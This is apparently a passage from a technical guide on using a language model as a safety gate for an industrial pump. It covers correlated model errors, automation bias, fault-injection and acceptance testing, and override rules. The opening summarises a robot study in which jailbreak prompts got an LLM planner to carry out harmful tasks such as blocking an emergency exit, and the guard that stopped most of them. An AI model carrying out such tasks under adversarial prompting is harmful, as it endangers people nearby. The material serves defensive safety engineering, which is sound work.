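The researchers tested seven harmful tasks, such as blocking an emergency exit or knocking a shelf onto a person, with ten wordings each in three types of simulated environment. When prompts were designed to defeat the planning model's own safeguards, the robot carried out 92.3% of the harmful tasks without RoboGuard, 2.3% with it, and 5.2% with it when the attacker could see RoboGuard's internal state. Every safe task still succeeded, but there were only ten. On a real robot, the attack succeeded in all 35 trials without RoboGuard and in none with it. No failures in 35 trials is still compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 8%, at 95% confidence.

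Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always obeys the specific rules, but not that the rules are right. The remaining failures came from rules that the second model missed or got wrong. In some trials, for instance, it had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon. When the researchers stopped this model from reasoning step by step, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 4.3% to 12.8% in one set of environments. RoboGuard also depends on an accurate map. In one trial the map initially contained no people, so RoboGuard added a restriction only when the robot found somebody.

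For the pump, a similar design would have a model read the logs and write "discharge pressure below 5 bar" as a rule for the controller to enforce. The controller would enforce that rule perfectly, but the model might miss the gasket and never write it. The model's rules should therefore only add to the engineers' restrictions, never relax them. The attack tests also provide little evidence about ordinary mistakes, since the unprotected robot carried out only 1.3% of the harmful tasks when someone simply asked for them.

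### Counting votes for permission

A channel is one complete path from inputs to a verdict. When a gate has several channels, the designer has to decide how many must return GRANT. The table assumes that every channel has the pump model's error rates (1% on unsafe requests and 3% on safe ones) and that the errors are independent.

| Rule for permission | Unsafe requests permitted | Wrong permissions a year | Safe requests refused | False stops a year |
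|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 2 | 3% | 294 |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 0.02 | 5.9% | 579 |
| Either of two | 1.99% | 4 | 0.09% | 9 |
| At least two of three | 0.03% | 0.06 | 0.26% | 26 |

Requiring both grants reduces the chance of a wrong permission from 0.01 to 0.0001 (0.01 × 0.01) but nearly doubles the chance of a false stop, from 0.03 to about 0.059 (1 − 0.97²), because a safe request has to pass twice. Accepting either grant reduces false stops but nearly doubles wrong permissions. Requiring two grants out of three looks best overall because it reduces both kinds of error, and many plants use this arrangement for sensors.

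The names for these rules can be misleading. Process engineers usually count votes for a shutdown, so they may call a pair "one out of two" if either channel can trip the plant. The pump's designers would call the same pair "two out of two" if they were counting permissions to start. A specification should state what each vote is for, because wiring "one out of two" as a permission rule would double the number of wrong starts.

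### Common causes

The gains in the table disappear as the channels begin to fail together. A common-cause failure is a single cause that makes several channels fail, such as a log that omits the removed valve. Safety engineers often model it with a beta factor, the share β of each channel's failures that also affect the other channel. If each channel fails with probability p, then

P(both wrong) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

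With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this gives 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.11%. The shared part contributes more than ten times as much as the coincidences. The plant can't reduce the shared part by adding channels with the same shared cause, so about 0.1% of unsafe requests will still pass, or one every five years.

A more direct measure is the probability c that the second channel is wrong when the first is wrong. If the first channel is wrong with probability p, the chance that both are wrong is p × c.

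| Relationship between the channels | c | Both wrong | Wrong permissions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 0.01% | 0.02 |
| 10% common-cause share | 11% | 0.11% | 0.22 |
| Second errs in 30% of the first's errors | 30% | 0.3% | 0.6 |
| Second errs in 60% of the first's errors | 60% | 0.6% | 1.2 |
| Identical errors | 100% | 1% | 2 |

At c = 30%, the second channel still prevents 1.4 of the two wrong permissions a year, but the number remaining is 30 times what we would calculate by assuming the channels are independent. Shared errors reduce this benefit without necessarily reducing the number of false stops. If the channels share 60% of their wrong permissions because both read the same incomplete log, but refuse safe requests independently, the second channel causes 285 extra false stops and prevents 0.8 wrong permissions. It is then worthwhile only if a wrong permission does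 more than about 360 times as much harm as a false stop, compared with about 140 times if the channels are fully independent.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, at least two separately written versions of a program failed on the same input significantly more often than independence would predict. Software engineers had hoped to get independence by having separate teams write the same program. For the experiment, 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a missile-launch decision program without communicating. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) recounts that every version had to pass 200 test cases before it was run on a million random ones.

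The programmers had no contact with each other, but they worked from the same specification and found the same parts difficult. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes the shared failures to common readings of ambiguous requirements, common design strategies and overlapping reasoning.

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment using five AI coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 test cases. Of a million further cases, at least two programs failed together on 429, compared with the 115 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. Many programs contained the same geometrical mistake of using the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

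Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. However, one program had 10,469 failures, and without it the single-program average would have been about 173. Much of the gain therefore came from outvoting that program, which a longer acceptance test might have rejected.

### How often language models share errors

Several studies have measured shared errors between language models, but they report different probabilities, most of which cannot be used as c. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard and 349 on another. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) examined wrong answers to legal questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tested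 38 models on ten benchmarks.

The other three studies are closer to a vote at a gate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) looked for questions that every model in a pool got wrong.

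| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Chance that two models give the same wrong answer, when both are wrong | 60% and 42% (random choice: 33% and 13%) |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | How often failing models choose the same wrong option | 87% |
| Tieman and Markou | Chance that two models give the same wrong answer, when at least one is wrong, corrected for chance | 0.17 for pairs with the most similar output patterns, 0.09 for the least similar |
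| Hossain and colleagues | Correlation between two models' errors | 0.56 |
| Kohli | Chance that all nine models are wrong | 5.1% |
| Kohli | Chance that a unanimous verdict is right | 90.9% |
| Chen | Chance that all 67 models are wrong on a mathematics question | 5.2% |

The 60% from Kim and colleagues is easy to misuse as c. It measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, and doesn't measure how often both are wrong. At a gate with only two verdicts, the same measure would always be 100%, because two models that are both wrong about an unsafe request have both returned GRANT.

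The correlation from Hossain and colleagues does convert to c. If two models have the same error rate e and their errors have correlation ρ, then

c = e + ρ(1 − e)

The three models were right 92% of the time on average, so c is about 0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92, or 60%. A majority vote of the three was right 93.3% of the time, compared with the roughly 98% expected if their errors were independent. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, since models that correctly contradict a wrong label are all marked wrong. Even so, the result does not support the assumption that models from three suppliers fail independently.

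Pairing a strong model with a weaker one makes their errors less correlated but does not necessarily reduce the risk. In the same study, the errors of frontier models and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07, but the small models were wrong in about a third of all cases. The same calculation, adapted for unequal error rates, implies that a small model would be wrong in roughly 43% of the cases where a frontier model is wrong. If it had a similar error rate at the pump, it would also refuse many more safe requests.

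Adding more models helps less and less. Kohli estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth with the formula

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine models with an average correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent models, and no number of similar models could exceed 2.6. The panel's task had contested answers, which Kohli settled by a majority of 100 human annotators, so some of the panel's "errors" are defensible readings. Chen notes that with three or more models, the correlations between pairs do not determine how often all of them fail at once. A plant therefore has to count those failures directly.

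The form of the question also affects how often every model fails. In Chen's tests, at least one model correctly answered almost every graduate-level science question in multiple-choice form. When 79 of those questions required free answers, every model failed on the same ten. A gate's verdict resembles a multiple-choice answer, but reaching it can require finding a temporary gasket in forty pages of logs, which is closer to answering an open question.

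None of these studies used shift logs or restart requests, so c for the pump could be higher or lower. Measuring it takes many cases. If the first model wrongly grants 1% of unsafe requests, a test with 3,000 unsafe requests yields only about 30 errors on which to observe the second model. Until the plant has such data, it should not claim that adding a second model that reads the same text reduces risk.

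Using different inputs makes checks more independent than using models from different suppliers. Two models that read the same incomplete log both lack the information it omits, whoever trained them. Any fault in the program that searches the permits and writes the prompt also affects both models. A position switch on the valve does not rely on the log or that program, and neither does a fitter who inspects the pump in person.

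### People as a channel

A person who approves the model's verdict is also a channel, and the same arithmetic applies. Here c is the probability that the person approves an unsafe request after the model has returned GRANT. It can be much higher than the rate at which the same person would miss the hazard without the model. The cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without looking for evidence against it.

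With the pump's figures, an approver has little reason to stay alert. A supervisor who reviews every grant sees 9,508 a year, about 26 a day, and only two of the 9,508 are wrong. At ten minutes each, proper reviews would take nearly 1,600 hours a year, close to a full-time job. A supervisor with other work will probably spend a few seconds on each grant, and will almost always be right to approve it.

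The flood of alarms before the Fort Totten collision and the cab warnings on British trains raised a similar problem, but neither case gives a value for c at a gate.

A plant can measure c by mixing in dummy requests, in which a prepared record shows a hazard and the screen displays GRANT. Airport security similarly inserts images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans. If the supervisor approves 30 of 100 dummies, c is about 30%, and the supervisor and model together allow roughly 0.6 wrong starts a year. The program must block the permission for every dummy, whatever the supervisor answers.

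The approval step should also ask for a fact that the model did not supply. For example, the form could require the number stamped on the installed relief valve. Somebody would then have to go to the pump to read it, and could not do so if the valve were missing. An "approve" button alone makes it easy for the supervisor to agree with the screen without checking. As with the inspection described earlier, the supervisor should record the finding before seeing the model's verdict.

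Finally, the designer has to decide what the supervisor may overrule. In Misra and colleagues' supervised mode, a model may propose limited corrective actions for human approval only when the procedural preconditions hold. The system's authority can shrink when evidence is poor, but it cannot grow just because the model's output labels an action necessary. The pump's interlock should therefore run before the supervisor sees the request and again before the motor starts, and no approval should bypass it.

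When the model returns DEFER, the supervisor and the interlock decide without it. If the supervisor can also overrule a WITHHOLD, the model is no longer an independent barrier for that request, because either the model or the supervisor can supply the grant. Some overrides are necessary because, on the assumed figures, about 60% of the model's refusals are mistaken. Requiring a second person to inspect the pump before each override would keep two channels but add up to 492 inspections a year.

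## Testing the gate and keeping it safe in service

A finished gate needs two test programmes, one for malformed or late outputs and one for wrong verdicts. Outputs can be malformed or late in only a few ways, so engineers can trigger nearly all of them and check that the pump stays isolated. They cannot list every way the model could reach a wrong verdict, because every shift log is different, so the second programme can only put an upper limit on how often the model grants an unsafe request.

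The two programmes match Zhao's distinction between debug testing, which looks for failures so that engineers can remove their causes, and acceptance testing, which estimates how often failures will happen in use. Debug testing concentrates on the hardest cases, while acceptance testing uses cases closer to ordinary use. The number of faults found is a poor guide to the failure rate, because faults differ widely in how often they cause failures. In a study of nine large IBM products, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, but removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

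### Forcing every fault of form and timing

Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose to see what the system does. For the pump, engineers replace the model with a small program that has the same network interface and returns scripted replies. Each script should include a case that a carelessly designed gate would handle incorrectly.

| Fault | How to force it | Trap to include |
|---|---|---|
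| Unparseable text | Return a page of prose | The prose contains GRANT |
| Empty reply | Return no text and normal metadata | The reasoning field contains a valid verdict line |
| Reply cut at the length limit | Set the stop reason to the limit | The verdict line is already complete |
| Refusal | Set the stop reason to refusal | A valid GRANT comes before the refusal |
| Contradictory verdicts | Return two verdict lines | GRANT comes last |
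| Time-out | Send a valid GRANT after the deadline | The text arrives one character a second |
| Duplicate or out-of-order reply | Replay an old GRANT | The first attempt's GRANT arrives during the second attempt |
| Provider error | Return an error code | The error page contains a valid verdict line |
| Silent substitution | Send requests to another model | The replies are well formed |

The first eight faults must leave the motor starter without a permission signal. Testers should measure this at the starter's terminals, because a program can log "withheld" while another route supplies the signal. They also need a control test to confirm that a valid GRANT produces a permission signal. Without it, a gate with a disconnected output cable would pass every fault test. For silent substitution, testers should record how many requests go through before the statistical alarm triggers.

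After any of the eight faults, the second attempt can produce one of the same eight faults or one of the three verdicts, which gives 88 sequences. A sequence may end in a permission only if the design allows a retry and the second reply is a valid GRANT. Testing all 88 sequences at 20 seconds each takes about half an hour, so the plant can repeat the tests after every software change.

The verdict line can be tested even more completely. `VERDICT K7MX42QP GRANT END` has 26 characters. Replacing each in turn with each of the other 94 printable characters gives 2,444 damaged lines, and the program must reject every one. The test takes seconds because it does not involve the model.

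Inputs need to be tested in the same way. When Feakins and colleagues tested spoken driving commands, one driver said "Slow down and move to the right lane". In the run with Claude Opus 4.5, speech recognition passed on an empty string, but the system still chose a lane change to the left. At the pump, testers can unplug a sensor, freeze a time stamp, or make the permit register return an empty list. The scripted model should return GRANT throughout, so that only the program's own checks can keep the pump isolated.

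Delays in these tests should be much longer than the model's usual response time, because some responses take far longer than average. In the same driving test, Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 17.5 seconds on average but 103 seconds at worst. Testers should also make each check crash, and cut the power or network just after the program has issued a permission. The permission should then expire within two seconds of being issued.

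CISA recommends testing first on equipment built for testing, then on realistic non-production systems with real hardware attached, and only then in production. For this gate, the second stage could use the real motor starter with the motor disconnected.

Fault injection can test nearly all the listed faults, but it can't reveal a kind of fault that nobody listed. When an unfamiliar fault occurs in service, engineers should add it to the test scripts.

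### How many unsafe cases are enough

Verdict testing uses the real model and requests whose correct answer is known to be a refusal. Suppose the model wrongly grants a share p of unsafe requests. The chance that it makes no wrong grant in n independent cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ

This explains the 299 cases needed to calibrate a threshold: if p were 1%, the chance of a clean result would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. A clean result is therefore unlikely unless the true rate is below 1%, and engineers say that it supports "below 1%" at 95% confidence. For any target rate p, the number of cases is

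n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

rounded up. A target of 0.1% requires 2,995 cases. A handy approximation is 3/p, so a target ten times stricter takes ten times as many cases.

As with calibration, a model that meets the target can still fail the test. A model that wrongly grants only 0.1% of unsafe requests has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 299 cases. A plant that wants to tolerate one wrong grant can decide in advance to test 473 cases instead, which supports the same claim.

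Engineers may not run 299 cases, find one error and then switch to a longer test. Repeating the test until it passes is also misleading. A model that wrongly grants exactly 1% of cases passes a single test about one time in twenty, but over ten fresh sets of cases it has about a 40% chance of passing at least once. If engineers change the prompt after a failure, they have a new system and need new cases to test it.

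The bound also does not apply to safe requests. A gate that refuses every request passes the test perfectly, so the plant has to measure false stops separately on safe requests.

### What the bound assumes

The calculation is valid only if the cases are independent, represent the requests the gate will receive, and run on a system that stays the same. Somebody also has to know the right answer to each case. Zhao lists the same conditions for safety functions and explains why language models make them hard to meet.

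Independence is easy to lose when a program generates the test cases. Suppose engineers write 60 templates, such as "permit open for the valve but filed under the pipe", and produce 50 versions of each by changing names and dates, giving 3,000 cases. If the model always treats all versions of a template alike, the test contains only 60 independent cases, and a result with no failures supports only the claim that the failure rate is below 4.9%. Asking the model the same question 50 times has the same problem.

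Whether the cases are representative depends on how the plant uses the gate. Suppose the model wrongly grants 0.1% of the 180 unsafe requests a year that the interlock can also judge (the easy group) and 9.1% of the 20 with hazards mentioned only in the logs (the difficult group). Together they produce the familiar two wrong grants a year:

180 × 0.001 + 20 × 0.091 = 2

A test drawn only from the easy group would give an error rate of 0.1%. During a maintenance shutdown, when perhaps half of all unsafe requests involve hazards found only in the logs, the same model would wrongly grant an average of 9.2 out of 200 unsafe requests, raising its error rate from 1% to 4.6%.

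For this reason, Zhao argues that reliability is a property of a model in a particular use, not of the model alone. In one evaluation he describes, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another, so its estimated reliability depended heavily on the assumed mix of the two. Zhao presents this as a research programme and has not validated the whole method. Even so, another plant's test results don't apply to the pump unless that plant's logs and hazards are similar.

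Wording can also affect accuracy. Zhao cites an experiment in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older model, varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. Test logs should therefore come from many shifts and contractors, so that they include a range of abbreviations and spelling mistakes.

A plant can still test the difficult group more heavily than it occurs in use, provided it weights the results afterwards:

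overall rate = 0.9 × (rate for the easy group) + 0.1 × (rate for the difficult group)

This also keeps the difficult group's rate visible, which the plant needs when the mix changes.

### Comparison with safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 limits dangerous failures for each safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4. The limit that applies depends on how often the plant needs the safety function. *Safety of machinery* (2023), an IEC guide to safety-related control systems, reproduces the threshold for high-demand use, which is more than one demand a year. A demand can mean an event that would cause harm if the safety function did not intervene. By that definition, only the 200 unsafe requests among the pump's 10,000 count as demands.

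The measure for high-demand use is the frequency of dangerous failures per hour. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains that this figure is equivalent to the hazard rate. On the assumed figures it is

2 / 8,760 hours ≈ 0.00023 per hour

or about 2.3 in 10,000. The upper limit for SIL 1 is 1 in 100,000, so the model alone is about 23 times too high. If only a tenth of the unsafe requests would actually cause harm, it would still be more than twice the limit.

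Using the wrong table hides this. The low-demand table does not apply to a gate that faces 200 demands a year. It allows a SIL 1 safety function to fail on up to 10% of demands, so a supplier who used it could wrongly claim that the model's 1% failure rate easily meets SIL 1.

The SIL 1 limit corresponds to 0.0876 wrong permissions a year, or 0.0438% of unsafe requests. To support a claim that the model alone meets this limit, it would have to be tested on about 6,800 cases without giving a wrong permission. The table extends the calculation to the higher levels, assuming that each case takes five seconds of model time and half an hour of an engineer's time.

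| Level | Wrong permissions at the limit | Failure-free cases | Model time | Engineers' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | One in 11 years | 6,800 | 9.5 hours | 2 working years |
| SIL 2 | One in 114 years | 68,000 | 4 days | 20 working years |
| SIL 3 | One in 1,140 years | 680,000 | 40 days | 200 working years |
| SIL 4 | One in 11,400 years | 6.8 million | 13 months | 2,000 working years |

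Collecting enough real requests for the test would take 34 years even for SIL 1. Passing the test would not be enough to claim the level, because a model's errors are systematic failures and the standard has many requirements besides the failure rate. The arithmetic supports allowing the model only to add refusals.

### The limits of proof by testing

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Testing a single copy until its first failure would take more than a million years on average. Testing ten thousand copies at once would still take 114 years.

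Repairing faults and extrapolating the improvement doesn't make the method workable. In one experiment, removing six bugs cut a program's failure probability per input from 98% to less than 0.1%. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The same problem applies to a team that fixes the pump's prompt after each wrong grant and assumes the next version is safe enough.

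Butler and Finelli's calculation gives much shorter testing times for systems that rarely have to act. If a test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing, but one that receives a single input a day needs only 1.3 years. The model time in the table looks practical because the pump's gate also receives few inputs. Butler and Finelli add that somebody must also judge whether each answer is right, which for a shift log takes far longer than the model takes to reply.

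Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, observed that requirements for critical software are often near or beyond the state of the art, and that rigorous demonstrations are usually missing for the most critical roles. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing when validating SIL 4 software, but acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

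A test of 299 or 2,995 cases is still useful. A model that wrongly grants 5% of unsafe requests would almost certainly fail the 299-case test. Showing that this rate is below 1% is useful for an additional safeguard, but it is poor assurance for the only safeguard protecting a crew from a pump without its relief valve.

### Keeping the tested system in place

Test results apply to a whole configuration, not just a named model. Zhao includes the model's weights, system prompt, sampling settings, document search, filters, stored replies and request routing. For the pump's gate, the configuration also includes a grammar, a verdict parser and the program that writes the prompt. The plant should number each complete configuration, store that number with every test result and permission, and withhold permission if the running configuration does not match the approved one.

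Pinning the model to one dated version prevents announced upgrades from reaching the gate, but a remote supplier can still change its filters or routing without changing the version name. Zhao cites a study that found ChatGPT's behaviour differed substantially between versions only months apart.

After a silent update, the earlier tests still describe the old system accurately, but the plant no longer has evidence that the old system is the one answering. Suppose an update raises the share of unsafe requests that the model grants from 0.1% to 3%. If the gate sends the model ten known unsafe test cases a day, the model has a 95% chance of wrongly granting at least one within ten days. About five or six real unsafe requests would arrive in that time, with roughly a one-in-six chance that the model grants at least one of them.

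The ten cases should be different each day. If errors repeat, the same ten cases could keep passing for a year while the model fails on others. A stored set of 2,995 cases provides ten a day for nearly ten months.

That stored set also makes planned upgrades quicker to test. The correct answers stay valid until the plant or its rules change, so engineers can reuse all 2,995 cases to test a new version in about four hours, provided they haven't used them to adjust the prompt. Once someone has changed the prompt to fix a failed case, that case belongs in the debug set, and a fresh one should replace it.

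Zhao suggests doing light monitoring between fuller acceptance tests, and writing claims that include their own limits. For the pump, such a claim might read: "In normal operation at this plant, configuration 14 wrongly grants less than 0.1% of unsafe requests, at 95% confidence, until anything in the configuration changes." This claim does not cover a maintenance shutdown, which falls outside "normal operation".

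### Proof tests

A proof test is a periodic test for dangerous faults that the built-in checks have missed. For hardware, the benefit of testing more often is easy to calculate. If a component develops hidden dangerous faults at a rate λ and staff test it at intervals T, it is out of action for an average share of the time of about

λT / 2

Suppose the relief valve's position switch sticks at "in place" once in 50 years. On average, it is stuck for about 1% of the time if it is tested yearly and less than 0.1% if it is tested monthly.

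The equipment, data and working practices around a model can change, even though a model with fixed weights does not wear out. For example, a technician moves a network cable, someone adds a field to the permit register, or a new contractor files permits differently. The proof test should therefore cover the whole path, from a real register entry and a real switch movement to the terminals of the motor starter. Staff must lock off the motor's power before the test, because a gate that fails it would otherwise start an unsafe pump.

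A monthly test could consist of twenty requests known to be unsafe. A model that grants 10% of unsafe requests would pass all twenty only 12% of the time, but one that grants 1% would pass 82% of the time. The test can therefore reveal a broken gate but can't confirm a low error rate. IEC similarly says that a proof test usually cannot cover every hidden fault in a complex component.

Some machinery needs a functional test to find hidden faults in its non-electronic parts. IEC cites test intervals of at most a month at SIL 3 and at most a year at SIL 2. These intervals are not meant for language models, but a monthly test would be a sensible start for the pump, with another test after any change to the logs, permits or wiring.

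### Finding wrong-side failures afterwards

Most wrong permissions cause no accident, and the operator sees a pump that started normally. Inspecting a random 5% of each year's permissions would take about 475 inspections a year. With two wrong permissions a year, those inspections would find one every ten years on average.

Comparing records works better. When a fitter closes a permit, ordinary software can check whether the pump started while the work was open. If it did, the gate has had a wrong-side failure, even if nobody entered the permit in time for the model to read it. The plant should also record every case in which the model returned GRANT and the interlock refused, because these are dangerous failures that would otherwise stay hidden. However, they come mostly from the easy group, so they provide little evidence about hazards that appear only in the logs.

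CISA recommends recording the time, inputs and outputs of AI systems, and identifying the AI separately from human users and other machines. The pump's log must also include the full prompt, the stop reason, the configuration number, the switch readings, the permission and the identity of anyone who overrode the verdict. Engineers can then find out whether the relevant fact was missing from the prompt, the model misread it, or someone bypassed the gate.

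The plant can also use the log to check the original claim that fewer than 0.1% of unsafe requests pass. If the claim is true, the plant should expect at most 0.2 wrong permissions a year, and the chance of two or more in one year is below 2%. Two in a year would therefore be strong evidence that the claim no longer holds, but even one is enough reason to take the model out of the gate until someone has found the cause. Restarting the program does not count as a repair, because a systematic failure remains until someone changes whatever caused it, such as the design or a procedure.

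### How false stops lead to overrides

The assumed model refuses 294 safe requests a year, or about one every 30 hours. Each refusal delays a crew that has usually done nothing wrong. CISA warns that false alarms from AI can cause unnecessary downtime, distract operators and lead to further human error.

Industrial plants have had problems for decades with too many alarms hiding the important ones. In July 1994, operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before an explosion. Excess alarms also hid the important ones before the later Fort Totten collision.

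An interlock that blocks normal work creates pressure to bypass it. In August 2008, an explosion at a Bayer CropScience plant in Institute, West Virginia, killed two workers. Operators had bypassed an interlock that kept a reactive chemical out of a vessel until the solvent inside was hot enough. The temperature requirement was correct, but the plant's heater struggled to meet it, so bypassing the interlock had become part of starting the unit.

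Overrides can do more harm at the pump than the model's errors. The model refuses 492 requests a year, 198 of them correctly. If supervisors override one refusal in ten without an inspection, about 20 unsafe requests a year get past the model, ten times as many as it grants by mistake. The interlock would stop most of them, but not those whose hazards appear only in the logs. The model refuses about 18 such requests a year, and overriding a tenth of them adds 1.8 wrong starts, nearly doubling the total.

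The plant should sort false stops by cause and fix the most common causes first, because telling staff to be careful will not remove their reason for overriding the gate. If 100 of the 294 false stops come from permits left open after fitters have finished the work, a reminder at the end of each shift could remove about a third of the false stops without changing the model. Any prompt change that reduces false stops must be tested on the unsafe cases again, because it may also have made the model more likely to grant requests.

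### Rules for overrides, resets and outages

Staff need these rules before the first disputed refusal, since a crew waiting to restart production is badly placed to invent them.

| Situation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Model refuses but the crew believes the pump is safe | Someone outside the crew inspects the pump and records the finding; the override covers one start and expires after 30 minutes |
| Interlock refuses | No override; staff correct the condition or repair the sensor |
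| Engineers need to bypass the gate to work on it | The motor's power stays locked off until they have removed the bypass and tested the gate |
| Gate restarts after a crash or power cut | It withholds permission and discards old verdicts, permissions and waiting requests |
| A check has found a dangerous fault | No restart until staff have repaired the fault and repeated the relevant tests |
| Model is unavailable | The shift manager declares an outage and staff follow the manual procedure |

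An override that stays active until somebody cancels it lets every later request bypass the gate. Limiting the override to one start makes the next request go through the gate again. The plant should also review what share of refusals staff override for each refusal reason, because a rising share means either that the gate is wrong too often or that staff have stopped trusting it.

Resetting the gate must never start the pump. It should only allow a new request, which the operator then has to enter. The corresponding IEC rule for machinery allows a restart only if a safe condition is guaranteed and, after a dangerous fault, only once the safety system has been repaired and restored. If a gate needs several resets in one shift, staff should take it out of service and look for the cause.

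A single outage can affect several suppliers. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, cut off many users of both ChatGPT and Claude. An oversized configuration file had crashed Cloudflare's software, and the main disruption lasted about three hours. A plant that used one and kept the other as a backup could have lost both. Before paying for a second supplier, the plant should find out which networks and data centres the two suppliers share.

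At the pump's average request rate, a three-hour outage holds up three or four requests. Most can wait. If one is urgent, the interlock must still permit it, and two people do the checks that the model would have supported. One reads the logs and open permits, and the other inspects the pump. At an hour of combined work per request, checking a full day's requests would take about 27 hours of work, so the plant should decide in advance which pumps take priority.

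The program should not switch to the manual procedure by itself. If it did, an operator whose request was refused could unplug the network cable to work under different rules. The shift manager should confirm the outage from the error codes, record when it began and tell the next shift.

Staff also need to practise the manual procedure. One shift a month could run without the model, which would show whether the procedure still works.

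When the service returns, the gate should not process the requests that piled up, because the plant may have changed since operators entered them. Staff first run the twenty proof-test cases with the motor locked off, in case the supplier restored a different version. Operators then enter new requests for any pumps they still need.
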